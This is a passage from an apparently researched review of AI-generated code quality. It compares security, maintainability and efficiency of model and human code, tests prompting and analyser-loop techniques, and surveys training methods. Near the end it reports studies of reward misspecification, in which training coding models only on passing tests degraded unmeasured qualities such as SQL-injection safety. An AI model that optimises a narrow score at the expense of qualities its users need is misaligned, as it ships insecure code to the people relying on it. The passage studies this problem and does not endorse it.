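People and models also tended to make different mistakes. GPT-3.5's Python triggered 13,419 warnings about system commands that an attacker could tamper with, compared with 2,243 for the human code. In Java, 62% of DeepSeek-Coder's warnings concerned sensitive information in log files or debugging code that should have been removed before release. In C, half of the warnings for human code were about possible buffer overflows. The models' code had fewer of those warnings, but most of the models had more warnings about race conditions, in which the result depends on the order in which two operations run.

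The human C code had 58,061 warnings, more than any model's, but the human functions were about twice as long. Based on the study's average function lengths, the human C code had about 8 warnings per thousand lines, compared with 11 to 25 for the models. So people did worse in C per function but better per line.

If both versions do the same job, counting flaws per function is fairer, since a shorter solution with fewer flaws is better. However, Improta and colleagues suspect that the models' functions are short because they leave out error handling and unusual cases, and functions that do less would be expected to have fewer flaws. Static analysis can't determine whether they do the same job, because it doesn't show what the functions do when they run.

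The conditions were also unequal. The models saw only a function's first line and a short description, while the developers knew the whole project. The human versions also came from published projects, where other people may have reviewed and fixed them. A current agent can read the whole project, so it would be closer to the developers' position.

Improta and colleagues tested one recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks chosen for being among the most trouble-prone. Its code had security warnings on about a third of them and other defects on about two thirds. Because of how the tasks were chosen, these rates can't be compared with the ones in the table.

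### AI code that real projects kept

Developers select, edit and review what a model writes, so the code that ends up in a project may be better than the model's raw output. For *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found such code by searching GitHub for comments like "generated by ChatGPT" and working out which function or file each comment referred to. They then looked for human code of similar length in the same project and language and, if possible, the same folder. To make sure people had written it, they took it from before the project's first known use of AI. They found matches for 36,855 functions and other small units and for 7,471 whole files.

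The AI code did slightly better overall. CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were nearly identical (0.514 and 0.52). About half of all alerts concerned unused variables and code that never runs, which are mostly harmless. Without them, the overall rates would be roughly 5.6 and 6.6. Differences in structure, such as complexity and depth of nesting, were tiny.

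Mao and colleagues found that AI code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C, and fewer in Python and Java, which is almost the reverse of the pattern by language that Improta and colleagues found. The two studies used different analysers and models. In the Mao study, developers had accepted all the AI code and credited the AI in a comment, which may be a sign of unusual care. A manual check of 100 sampled functions also found 13 that were not clearly AI-generated.

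Mao and colleagues also found that AI code needed more follow-up work. The difference was small in the first week, but over 90 days developers changed the AI code more often and took longer to stop changing it. This may be partly because the human code came from periods when the project's size was stable, and code from such periods probably attracts fewer changes whoever wrote it. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) tested the related claim that AI code is disposable, meaning that projects merge it and soon replace it. The claim was false for most AI-assisted code, but not for code from autonomous agents.

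Google can do without comments and guesswork, because its tools record whether a person or an AI produced each piece of code as it is written. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, used these records to study 3.52 million code changes between April 2025 and April 2026. Over that year, the AI's share of new code in the company's major languages rose from 29% to 69%. These are some of the results for C++:

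| | AI rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|
| Efficiency warnings per line | 1.23 |
| Maintainability warnings per line | 1.08 |
| Correctness and safety warnings per line | 0.94 |
| Review comments that block a merge | 1.92 |
| Failed builds | about 1.3 |
| Changes that developers later reverted | about 0.9 |

The high figure for blocking comments on AI code is a rate per change, and the median AI change touched 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human change. Reviewers may well have blocked AI code less often per line than human code.

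Efficiency is the clearest weakness. The AI code had about twice as many loops, relied less on the optimised functions in shared libraries, and more often copied data it could have moved. Between the start and end of the study, processor time grew by a factor of 1.31 for functions written mostly by AI and 1.25 for those written mostly by humans. Memory use grew by factors of 1.36 and 1.25. Tran and colleagues compared functions with similar amounts of editing and allowed for the growth of each application. But developers decide which work to give to an AI, and they may use it most on functions that are gaining new tasks and would have needed more computing power anyway.

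All the researchers work at Google, which sells AI models. That makes the unflattering results on efficiency more believable and the low rate of reverted changes slightly less so.

### Flaws per pull request and flaws per line

Many comparisons count flaws per pull request. The *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* from CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, used this measure to compare 320 pull requests that developers wrote with AI and 150 that people wrote alone. Readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI group, according to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*. But if the AI pull requests were three times as long, the number of problems per line would hardly differ.

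AI changes are larger than human ones in some datasets and smaller in others. Google's AI changes were larger, and *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that 34% of a small sample of agent commits added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of human commits in the same projects. But the AI commits that Mao and colleagues collected were smaller than the human ones.

The size of the changes can explain most of the difference in how many issues agents introduce. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written for Python projects. The average number of new issues per fix ranged from 0.5 for OpenAI's Codex to 8.3 for Cursor, but the agents did not differ significantly in issues per line changed. Cursor's average was also raised by one pull request, which contributed 233 of its 331 issues.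 About 16% of all the fixes introduced at least one issue. The study included no human fixes, so it can't show whether that rate is higher than the human one.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), the largest field study, has the same gap. They collected 302,579 commits that carry the signature of one of five AI tools, from 6,299 projects, then ran static analysers before and after each commit and found 484,366 new issues. Nearly nine in ten were "code smells", signs of poor maintainability such as unused variables or error handlers that catch everything. Only 9.1% of commits introduced any issues, and those introduced 17.5 on average.

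Some were serious. In Firecrawl, a popular web-scraping tool, the agent Devin added a line that used the variable `cache`, which didn't exist at that point in the program. Anyone who ran that part of the program got an error, and the maintainers took 42 days to fix it.

The results are more mixed than the title, which suggests that AI code is piling up debt. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 removed and 432,748 added), but they introduced about three security issues for every two they fixed.

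Liu and colleagues then checked the latest version of each project and found that 22.7% of the issues were still there. The share was about the same for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%). This suggests that developers remove most issues early, often by rewriting or deleting the code, and that the rest tend to stay. Code smells in human code can also last a long time, and we can't tell from this study which last longer because it has no human comparison. Liu and colleagues left one out on purpose because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a commit that looks human may contain AI-written code.

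### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

He and colleagues studied the third question by following 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They dated each adoption by the project's first Cursor configuration file. Most projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

The difference-in-differences method compares the change in warnings in projects that adopt Cursor with the change in similar projects that don't. It compares both over time and between projects because most codebases collect more warnings as they grow, and adopters may have been more active from the start. Suppose a project goes from 100 warnings to 150 after adopting Cursor, while similar projects without it go from 100 to 115 over the same months. The adopter's warnings grew by a factor of 1.5 and the others' by 1.15. Since 1.5/1.15 is about 1.30, the estimated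 effect of Cursor is a 30% increase.

This works only if the adopter would have developed like the other projects had it not adopted Cursor. To make that plausible, He and colleagues chose 1,380 comparison projects in the same languages and with similar activity in the preceding months. They also checked that the two groups hadn't already been drifting apart before adoption. These are the average changes they attribute to Cursor:

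| | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Cognitive complexity of the codebase | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month. That gain in speed was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

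However, the warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase, so they grow with its size. He and colleagues fitted a second model that accounts for changes in each project's size and activity. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but increased complexity by 9%. Adopting Cursor therefore left projects with more problems mainly because they had more code, and only slightly because the code was more complicated.

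He and colleagues also found that warnings and complexity slow later work. That slowdown can't be the main reason the speed gain vanished, because complexity would have had to roughly quadruple to cancel the gain. They think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. A configuration file shows only that someone tried the tool. Some comparison projects probably used Copilot or ChatGPT as well, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to the usual practice at the time, not the effect of AI as such. The data end in August 2025, and today's agents are much stronger.

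GitClear, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reports in a widely cited claim that the share of copied code has been rising and that developers reorganise existing code less often. Kadam mentions this as background, not as evidence. A trend across all code can have many causes, and the studies with a comparison group don't support the idea that AI is causing this one. He et al. found no significant change in duplication, and Mao et al. found fewer duplicated lines in AI files (14.3%) than in matched human files (27.6%).

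### Whether newer models do better

Kadam gives the broadest answer, finding that more capable models write more secure and maintainable code but not more efficient code. Kadam compared thirteen models that were all current in 2026, so the differences between weaker and stronger models may not match the change from one year to the next.

For security, the SusVibes benchmark has results from both 2025 and 2026. The first column below comes from Zhao and colleagues' original test and the second from Haynes, who used a slightly different version of the benchmark:

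| | Claude 4 Sonnet, 2025 | Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working code | 57.0% | 87.2% |
| Working and secure | 11.8% | 37.4% |
| Working but insecure | 45.2% | 49.8% |
| Insecure share of working code | 79% | 57% |

The share of tasks with a working, secure solution tripled. The share with a working but insecure solution also rose, because the newer model produces working but vulnerable code for many tasks that the older model couldn't do. A team that merges whatever passes its tests would therefore merge slightly more insecure code from the newer model. People can cite the second row to argue that security is improving, or the third to argue the opposite.

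Sonar has published less encouraging results. Kadam cites its finding that a newer model passed more tests on Java assignments but made more severe mistakes. Sonar also found no direct link between how many tests a model passes and how many issues its passing solutions contain.

Differences in which tasks the models solve could produce this result even if newer models are better at everything. Suppose an old model solves only 50 easy tasks, with one issue in each solution. A new model solves the same 50 with an average of 0.8 issues, plus 50 hard ones with two issues each. The new model has fewer issues on the tasks that both solved, but its overall average is 1.4 issues per solution instead of 1. To avoid this, a comparison has to use only the tasks that both models solved.

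The measures also differ, since Sonar counts an analyser's warnings and SusVibes runs security tests on the code. If a model learns to block an attack in a way the analyser doesn't recognise, its SusVibes score will improve but its warning count won't. Merely writing longer programs may raise a model's warning count without changing its SusVibes score.

The sources agree most about efficiency. Kadam cites EvalPerf, which found in 2024 that larger models didn't write faster code, and his own results for current models suggest the same. Google's production data show the same weakness in code that people had reviewed. One likely reason is that ordinary tests rarely fail code for being slow, so a model can get better at passing them without writing faster code.

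### What a fair comparison would need

SusVibes can't show whether agents write less secure code than people, because the developers who first wrote its features all left in the flaws it tests for and would score zero. If new developers wrote the same features without being told about the flaws, the same tests could compare them with the agents. Even a few dozen tasks would show whether 37% is a poor or good score.

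In most studies of maintainability, the human code has started with an advantage. METR's human patches, for example, had already been through review. A fair test would compare first drafts from both, or let the agents respond to reviewers' comments as people do, and then have people extend both versions. Neither CodeThread nor the trial by Borg and colleagues had people extend code that a current agent had written by itself.

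Performance benchmarks often compare AI-written code with unusually fast human code. On EffiBench, GPT-4's solutions took 3.12 times as long to run as the human ones on average, according to Kadam, but EffiBench uses fast reference solutions, as do GSO and SWE-fficiency. Researchers need to compare the agent's code with code that ordinary developers write when nobody has mentioned speed, running both on the same workload.

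For accessibility, the missing experiment in which agents and people build the same site would also need disabled users to test both versions.

Experiments like these are becoming harder to replace with data from real projects. At Google, the share of C++ changes written mostly by people fell from 72% to 40% in one year. Code from before AI tools will always be available, but it becomes less comparable each year as languages, libraries and security practices change. Researchers who want to know how today's developers would do without AI will increasingly have to pay them to work without it.

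## Whether asking for quality or adding feedback tools produces it

A team that dislikes its agent's code can tell the agent to write secure and maintainable code, have it criticise its own work, or show it an analyser's warnings and let it try again. Researchers have published hundreds of such techniques, and most report a gain. But of the 628 studies that Kadam reviewed, only 70 measured any quality attribute besides the technique's own target, and few gave the baseline as many model calls as the technique.

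### Quality on request and quality by default

Three benchmarks score models on quality requirements that the prompt states:

- RACE, by Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correctness*, adds requirements to programming problems. A prompt might ask for lines of at most 60 characters, or for a solution with exactly two functions.
- Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *NoFunEval*, have models edit existing code and name the attribute to improve, such as memory use or security.
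- Gunnu, Guttula and Patel (2025), in *CIFE*, give models 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven requirements each, such as masking a password as the user types it.

A high score on these benchmarks shows that a model follows instructions about quality, but not what it writes when nobody mentions quality. An agent could use placeholders in every database query when told to, yet still paste the visitor's text into the command on the club's search page, where the issue doesn't include a security requirement. Kadam therefore treats RACE and NoFunEval as tests of compliance, not default quality. A team needs both compliance and default quality because it will never think of every requirement.

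Compliance also falls quickly when a prompt combines requirements. Zheng and colleagues put two to five requirements into each problem and counted the solutions that worked and met all of them. With five, almost every model scored close to zero. Models also had defaults that were hard to override. When told to write names like `searchMembers` instead of the usual Python style, `search_members`, models such as CodeLlama and WizardCoder complied less than 30% of the time.

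CIFE shows the same drop. These are the results for the weakest model and the two strongest:

| | Requirements met, on average | Met all of them | Met all and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 2B | 69.1% | 17.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 84.0% | 72.0% |

Much of this is arithmetic. A model that meets each of seven requirements 92.4% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all seven about 58% of the time (0.924⁷). GPT-4o did slightly better than that. The grades are approximate, because GPT-4o-mini judged both compliance and correctness by reading the code, without running it.

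All these models are obsolete, but long lists of requirements still cause trouble for agents that work on whole repositories. The best agent in *ANCHOR* (2026), Cline with Claude Opus 4.8, satisfied 70.1% of standalone constraints but met the full checklist in only 19.0% of tasks. It completed 43.6% of tasks, so in at least 24.6% of all tasks it must have finished the work but broken at least one rule.

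### Ten techniques on an equal budget

Kadam's review includes an October 2026 experiment that compares ten techniques on four main models: Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. Three of the techniques fine-tune the model, and the other seven need no training. Every technique has the same budget of model calls per task (1, 4, 8 or 16), and calls that only criticise code count towards it.

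One of the seven, best-of-n, serves as the baseline. It generates n separate solutions from the plain prompt and keeps the highest-ranked one. Kadam's ranking rule discards solutions that fail the example tests in the prompt, then picks the one with the lowest weighted count of warnings from the analysers Pylint, Bandit and Safety. Safety checks a program's libraries for known flaws.

A technique that uses four calls needs a baseline that also uses four. Suppose four plain attempts at a task have 30, 26, 22 and 18 issues per thousand lines. A single attempt averages 24, and best-of-4 keeps the one with 18. A self-critique technique that uses four calls and ends up with 21 is better than the average single attempt but worse than best-of-4.

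Kadam's results for self-critique are similar. On all four models, it left 0.92 to 4.08 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than a single attempt, but 4.16 to 5.36 more than best-of-4.

That comparison favours best-of-4, though, because its ranking rule uses some of the warnings in the final count. Kadam therefore prioritises four measures that the rule doesn't use: cognitive complexity, an LLM judge's rating of readability and maintainability, and the shares of working, secure programs on CWEval and BaxBench. Four measures on four models give 16 comparisons for each technique. The table counts a win or a loss only if the difference exceeds the 95% margin of error.

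| Technique, with four calls | Better than best-of-4 | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction that names the attribute to improve | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Planning the program's structure first | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Self-critique and revision | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Reviewer agent with a rubric | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Style guides and secure examples in the prompt | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Analyser loop | 1 | 10 | 5 |

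With a budget of four calls, every technique lost to best-of-n more often than it won. Larger budgets didn't change the overall result. With 8 or 16 calls, only the analyser loop and, on one model, the added style guides and examples left fewer maintainability issues than best-of-n.

Kadam sampled the plain solutions with more randomness than the prompted ones, which gave the ranking rule more variety to choose from. His conclusions stayed the same when he repeated best-of-4 with less randomness. But on a five-point scale, human raters' average score for each technique was within 0.19 points of best-of-4's, which is less than the margin of error of 0.26. So the experiment is good evidence that these techniques don't beat sampling, but weaker evidence that they produce worse code.

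### What a quality instruction changes

The simplest technique is to add a sentence asking for quality. With a single call, there is no ranking rule, so any effect must come from the instruction. The instruction raised the rate of maintainability issues on all four models, by 3.99 to 7.11 per thousand lines. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer, so issues per program rose too.

One possible reason is that the models added helper functions, checks and comments, which gave the analysers more to flag. The instruction seems to have had little effect on the other quality measures. Cognitive complexity hardly changed, and any increases in the main judge's ratings were at most 0.14 points. A second judge from another company didn't confirm those gains. For security, the instruction lowered the CWEval score on three models and raised it by 11.37 points on the fourth, Gemma 4 31B.

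The prompts used to measure maintainability issues came from RACE and NoFunEval, so they already stated a specific requirement before the general instruction was added. This is an important limitation, because the instruction might do more when the prompt says nothing about quality. Another of Kadam's benchmarks, PythonSecurityEval, gives some evidence against that possibility. Its 470 programming requests from Stack Overflow don't come with maintainability requirements. With four calls and the same ranking rule, the share of programs with at least one maintainability issue was still 7.4 to 9.2 percentage points higher with the instruction than without it.

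Sun and colleagues had three models write patches for real issues from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, using prompts and feedback based on the ISO/IEC 25010 quality attributes. They measured the patches' security, maintainability and performance together to see whether improving one would harm another, and concluded that optimising these attributes through prompts is unstable. As Kadam points out, Sun and colleagues didn't match the budgets, so their study can't show whether the extra calls would have been better used for more attempts.

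Specific instructions have worked better. In NoFunEval, GPT-4 made programs 1.30 times as fast on average when the request only named the goal, and 2.38 times as fast when it also included hints about which programming concepts to use. The reference edits achieved a speedup of 3.7. For maintainability, the hints raised GPT-4's score from 33.2 to 51.1 out of 100. However, Singhal and colleagues wrote the hints by hand for each task, using knowledge of the answer that a team usually doesn't have in advance. GPT-4 is also obsolete, and a current model may need fewer hints.

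The prompt with which Orlanski and colleagues reduced structural erosion was specific too, since it named the faults to avoid.

### One round of an analyser loop

An analyser loop names the faults automatically. In Kadam's version, a round on the club's search page might go like this:

1. **Inspect.** The three analysers check the page's code. Bandit warns about possible SQL injection, and Pylint reports that neither the file nor the function has a description at the top.
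2. **Select.** The loop passes on at most three findings, with security first. Here there are only three, so the model receives them all, along with the code.
3. **Revise.** The model uses a placeholder for the search term and writes the two descriptions.
4. **Accept or reject.** The loop keeps the new version only if it passes the example tests and has fewer findings. It does, so the loop ends with a clean report.

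The round fixed the page's most dangerous flaw. The slow loop, the unlabelled search box and the duplicate date function are still there, because none of these analysers reported them. Two of the three fixes were descriptions that may or may not help the next developer.

The figures for Gemma 4 31B show how much depends on the measure:

| | Single attempt | Best-of-4 | Analyser loop, four calls |
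|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per thousand lines | 26.52 | 19.23 | 10.19 |
| Judge's rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | 9.83 | 8.86 | 9.01 |
| Programs with a security warning | 44.8% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| Working and secure on CWEval | 49.5% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| Working and secure on BaxBench | 33.0% | 40.1% | 38.4% |

The loop removed 62% of the maintainability issues, far more than best-of-4 did, but the judge clearly preferred best-of-4. Similarly, the loop cut the share of programs with a security warning by two thirds, but it did only about as well as best-of-4 when measured by tests and attacks.

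### Fewer warnings, lower ratings

The judge could be wrong, but the second judge also rated the loop's code below best-of-4's on three of the four models, and never above it. Human ratings didn't favor the loop's code either. Before looking at any automated scores, Kadam rated 440 programs, and those with more warnings tended to get much lower ratings (a rank correlation of −0.81). If that link held for the loop's code, it should have scored higher than best-of-4's, which had almost twice as many issues on Gemma 4 31B. Instead it scored 0.14 points lower, which is within the margin of error.

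This is probably because warnings are only a sign of unclear code. When a model writes a program without seeing the warnings, a clean report tends to go with clear code, because the same care produces both. Best-of-4 relies on this correlation when it chooses among complete programs. In the loop, the model can remove each warning with a small local edit and leave the rest as confusing as before, so a clean report is no longer good evidence of clear code. Kadam cites a user study of another tool in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks.

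The judge still rated the loop's code higher than a single attempt on three of the four models. Teams whose projects must pass these analysers before merging also have good reason to use the loop, because it helps code pass them better than any other technique that needs no training. The accessibility Skill with contrast-checking scripts succeeded for a similar reason, since its scripts measure poor contrast directly.

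The form of the feedback also matters. Kadam describes an earlier experiment in which CodeLlama-70B tried to speed up its own programs. Its revised programs took 51.9% longer to run when it received only total running time and memory use, but 9.6% less time when it received a line-by-line profile of both. The model is obsolete, but totals give any programmer little idea of which lines to improve.

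### Working code that stops working

A revision can also break code that worked. Kadam measured this first on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python exercises with extra hidden tests. Compared with a single attempt, the analyser loop lowered the share of correct solutions by 9.94 percentage points on Gemma 4 31B, 6.17 on Claude Opus 5.5 and 5.05 on the smaller Gemma model. On gpt-oss-120b, the share rose by 3.59 points. The loop kept only revisions that passed the example tests, but those tests evidently missed many errors.

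Kadam also tested the techniques on programming contests held after July 1, 2026, which none of the models can have seen in training, and no technique differed clearly from a single attempt. The losses on the older exercises may have occurred because the models had memorised solutions and did worse when a technique pushed them away from those solutions. Or a model that already solves 96% of the exercises may have had so little room to improve that any sizeable change would be a loss. The contest results don't show which explanation is right, and with a margin of error of about six points, they could also hide a small loss.

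The results on repository tasks are less reassuring. On DeepSWE, where the loop passes feedback between complete agent runs, Opus 5.5 resolved 75.2% of tasks in a single run and 66.2% with the loop. Planning, self-critique and added examples also lowered its score by 6.7 to 8.1 points. Among the four main models, only Opus had losses beyond the margin of error. But Kadam also ran DeepSWE on nine other models. Across all 13, the analyser loop scored an average of 2.5 points lower than a single run, and it did worse on 11 of them. A pattern that consistent probably isn't due to chance, though all the models worked on the same 113 tasks.

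An older feedback loop had a better result. Kadam reports that Blyth and colleagues gave GPT-4o warnings from Bandit and Pylint over ten rounds and rejected any revision that failed a test. The share of programs with a Bandit warning fell from 45% to 13%, while the share that worked rose by about ten percentage points. Only a little over a third of GPT-4o's programs worked at first, so it had more to gain from revising them than today's models do.

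### Sixty-six published techniques

Kadam chose the ten techniques, and others might work better. He therefore ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, choosing the most cited as well as recent ones with the largest reported gains. By point estimates, 51 improved every measure of their target compared with a single attempt, which explains the optimism in the literature.

The results were different when the techniques were compared with best-of-n, with about four calls per task. On the main measure for each technique's target, the technique was better beyond the margin of error in one of 66 comparisons, worse in 22 and not clearly different in 43. The better result came from CodeChain, which has the model revise its code in reusable modules. Chance alone would produce about two such results, so CodeChain's is weak evidence.

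For the security techniques, too, fewer warnings did not reliably mean fewer flaws. Compared with best-of-n, 23 of the 29 techniques triggered fewer warnings from a rule-based detector, but only 6 produced a larger share of programs that were both working and secure.

Some techniques use many more than four calls and others only one, so Kadam also compared each family of techniques with best-of-n at a similar cost. The number of techniques that beat best-of-n on every target measure, again by point estimates, rose only from 16 to 19. The larger limitation is that he ran all 66 on one medium-sized model, mostly on short programs. If a technique helps an agent navigate a large repository, that benefit is unlikely to show up on a task that fits in one file.

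### When "improve this code" makes it worse

Prolonged self-critique can also make code less secure. In an experiment that Kadam recounts, GPT-4o repeatedly revised ten secure C and Java programs to improve them, for 40 rounds in all. After five iterations, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. In a related study, adding a static analyser as a gatekeeper raised the share of cases with a hidden loss of security from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the analyser's rules didn't detect when the model removed a defensive check.

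NoFunEval suggests that such loops drift partly because a model can't reliably improve code by criticising itself if it can't recognise an improvement. Singhal and colleagues showed models two versions of the same code and asked which was better, once in each order. GPT-4 picked the more secure version both times for 92.7% of pairs, but the faster one for only 15.9%.

Both results are dated, and Kadam did not find the same decline in newer models. With four calls, enough for only one critique and revision, the share of working, secure programs on BaxBench rose slightly for all four models. On CWEval, it fell slightly for three and rose for one, with every change within the margin of error. These results are weak evidence of what happens when a team lets an agent keep revising its code overnight.

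### Standing instructions in the repository

Many teams now write their requirements in a repository file, such as `AGENTS.md`, which the agent reads at the start of each session. The club could add "Format all dates with `format_date`" to its file, which would make this unstated requirement explicit for every future task.

Such files seem to be a better place for rules than the conversation. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) tested agents over several turns as the user added and changed requirements. Agents' compliance declined much less from turn to turn for rules in the repository's policy file than for rules the user had given in conversation. Agents were also worse at following changed requirements than new ones, probably because the old version was still in the conversation.

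How a team arranges its instruction file may matter less than many developers think. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied four features of the instructions and measured how often one frontier agent followed a particular rule. The agent followed it about equally often with files of 25 to 500 lines. Splitting the instructions across several files had no detectable effect, and neither did a contradictory rule in a second file.

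The amount of code written in a session mattered more. Each additional function the agent wrote was associated with about 5.6% lower odds that it followed the rule. At a constant rate, an agent that started at 90% compliance would be at about 83% after ten more functions, but the decline was uneven and appeared on only two of the three tasks where the study could test for it. The researchers noticed the decline while inspecting the data and had not planned to test for it, so another study needs to confirm it.

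Neither study measured whether the resulting code was better. An agent that always uses `format_date` has followed the rule, but whether that improves the code depends on how good the rule is.

### What a team can reasonably do

The evidence favours rules that a program can check over general appeals for quality. "Use placeholders in database queries" is better than "write secure code" because it specifies an action that the team can verify. *SWE-IF* (2025) pairs every instruction in its benchmark with a program that returns pass or fail. The rules belong in the repository's instruction file. Agents never follow a long list completely, so the most important rules should also have an automatic check that runs before every merge.

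A team with money for extra model calls should first try spending it on several independent attempts and a sensible way of choosing between them. A reviewer agent or an elaborate pipeline then has to beat that result at the same cost. Four attempts by a coding agent mean four complete runs, so this makes more sense for a risky change than for fixing a typo. More attempts also don't guarantee more correct code. With best-of-4, Opus 5.5 resolved 71.9% of DeepSWE tasks, slightly fewer than with a single run, though the difference is within the margin of error.

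An analyser loop is worth adding for rules the team trusts, such as the one for SQL injection. They should limit the number of rounds and run the full test suite on the final version, including tests the agent hasn't seen. To judge the result, the team can attack the running program and have a developer read a sample of the changes.

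## Whether agents can be trained to respect requirements nobody stated

Prompts and feedback loops don't change the model, so a team has to apply them on every task. Training could make quality the default. AI companies already train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. The reward often depends only on whether the tests pass, in which case training may fail to improve the attributes that the tests don't check, or even make them worse.

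### When a score leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about this danger. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but every attribute uses up limited resources. A machine then maximises a score that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others.

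If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because at any higher level the machine could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to improve a measured one, and raise the score.

Suppose an agent has ten units of effort for a task and divides them between correctness (c) and maintainability (m), so that c + m ≤ 10. The club values the result at √c + √m, because the first units spent on either do the most good. The score counts only c:

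| Correctness (the score) | Maintainability | Value to the club |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the agent has effort to spare, so raising its score also helps the club. Once that spare effort is used up, the agent can raise its score only by taking effort away from maintainability, and the club ends up worse off than when it started.

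The damage stops at 3.16 because maintainability can't fall below zero here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that optimisation eventually pushes the value below any given level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough and, for every level of value, the attainable states at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set. The second condition roughly means that no gain in one attribute can make up for an unlimited loss in another. If the club valued the result at c + m instead, each point of correctness would make up for a lost point of maintainability, and ignoring maintainability would do no harm.

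### How well code fits the assumptions

A summary of the peer reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020) lists a concern about whether the paper's results apply to current real-world settings. The results apply only in part to code.

Working on some aspects of quality leaves less effort for others. Agents that used an accessibility Skill spent 41% to 54% more tokens than agents without one. But many good choices take almost no extra effort. Using a placeholder in a database query is no more work than pasting in the visitor's text, and the secure solutions in BaxBench were only slightly longer than the exploitable ones.

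Attributes can also support one another, since tidy code is easier to get right. Across Kadam's thirteen models, a model's solve rate on new contest problems correlated at −0.96 with its rate of maintainability issues and at 0.97 with its BaxBench score. The correlation with efficiency, measured by instruction counts, was only 0.22. These figures reflect everything that went into each model, including human-written code, so they don't isolate the effect of rewarding tests.

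Real training also stops long before the highest possible reward, and developers change the reward along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that letting a person update the reward over time can improve outcomes.

### What training on tests did to database code

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, tested the danger by training small Qwen2.5-Coder models with different rewards, one of which counted only passing tests. One of their datasets, SafeSQL, has 85 test tasks that involve writing a database query, and a static detector checks the answers for SQL injection vulnerabilities.

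Training on tests alone raised the share of the largest model's solutions that worked from 64.7% to 87.1%, but lowered the share without a detected injection flaw from 88.2% to 5.9%. The model, which has 7 billion parameters, wrote working code with no detected flaw on 50 of the 85 tasks before training and on 3 afterwards.

The other two datasets showed no such collapse. On tasks that cover a wider range of security flaws, the share of clean solutions fell from 39.0% to 34.8%. On algorithm problems scored by a type checker, it fell from 15.8% to 15.0%.

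Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the SafeSQL result, because a safe query is as easy to write as an unsafe one. The model may have settled on one style of query that passed the tests and used it everywhere, since nothing in the reward discouraged it. If so, an attribute left out of the reward can decline sharply even when it doesn't compete for resources, but it can also stay much the same.

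### Learning from edits and preferences

Early attempts to train for security used examples of fixed vulnerabilities. A secure program often differs from an insecure one in only a few tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If a fix changes 6 of a function's 150 tokens, ordinary training gives those 6 just 4% of the weight. SVEN, from 2023, and SafeCoder, from 2024, deal with this by masking the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In simplified form:

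loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ) / Σ mₜ

Here p(xₜ) is the probability the model gives to token t, given the tokens before it. The mask mₜ is 1 if the fix changed that token and 0 if it didn't, so the model learns only from the 6 changed tokens.

These methods have done poorly on tests that also check whether the code works. SafeCoder halved the share of working solutions on CWEval, as described earlier. When Yao and colleagues applied it to their 7-billion-parameter model, the share of SafeSQL solutions without a detected flaw hardly changed (88.2% before and 89.4% after), but the share that worked fell from 64.7% to 47.1%. It helped their smallest model more, raising the share of solutions that both worked and had no detected flaw from 20.0% to 32.9%.

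Preference pairs are another way to train. The model sees two programs for the same task, one marked as better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, the loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

where p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the better program gains probability relative to the worse one. For the club's search page, both programs might pass the tests while only one uses a placeholder.

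This loss covers whole programs, so the few security-relevant tokens can again have too little influence on training. Kadam describes Localized Preference Optimization, which applies the loss only to those tokens. Its developers had found that a preference method without this restriction was ineffective.

### Why a quality reward needs tests

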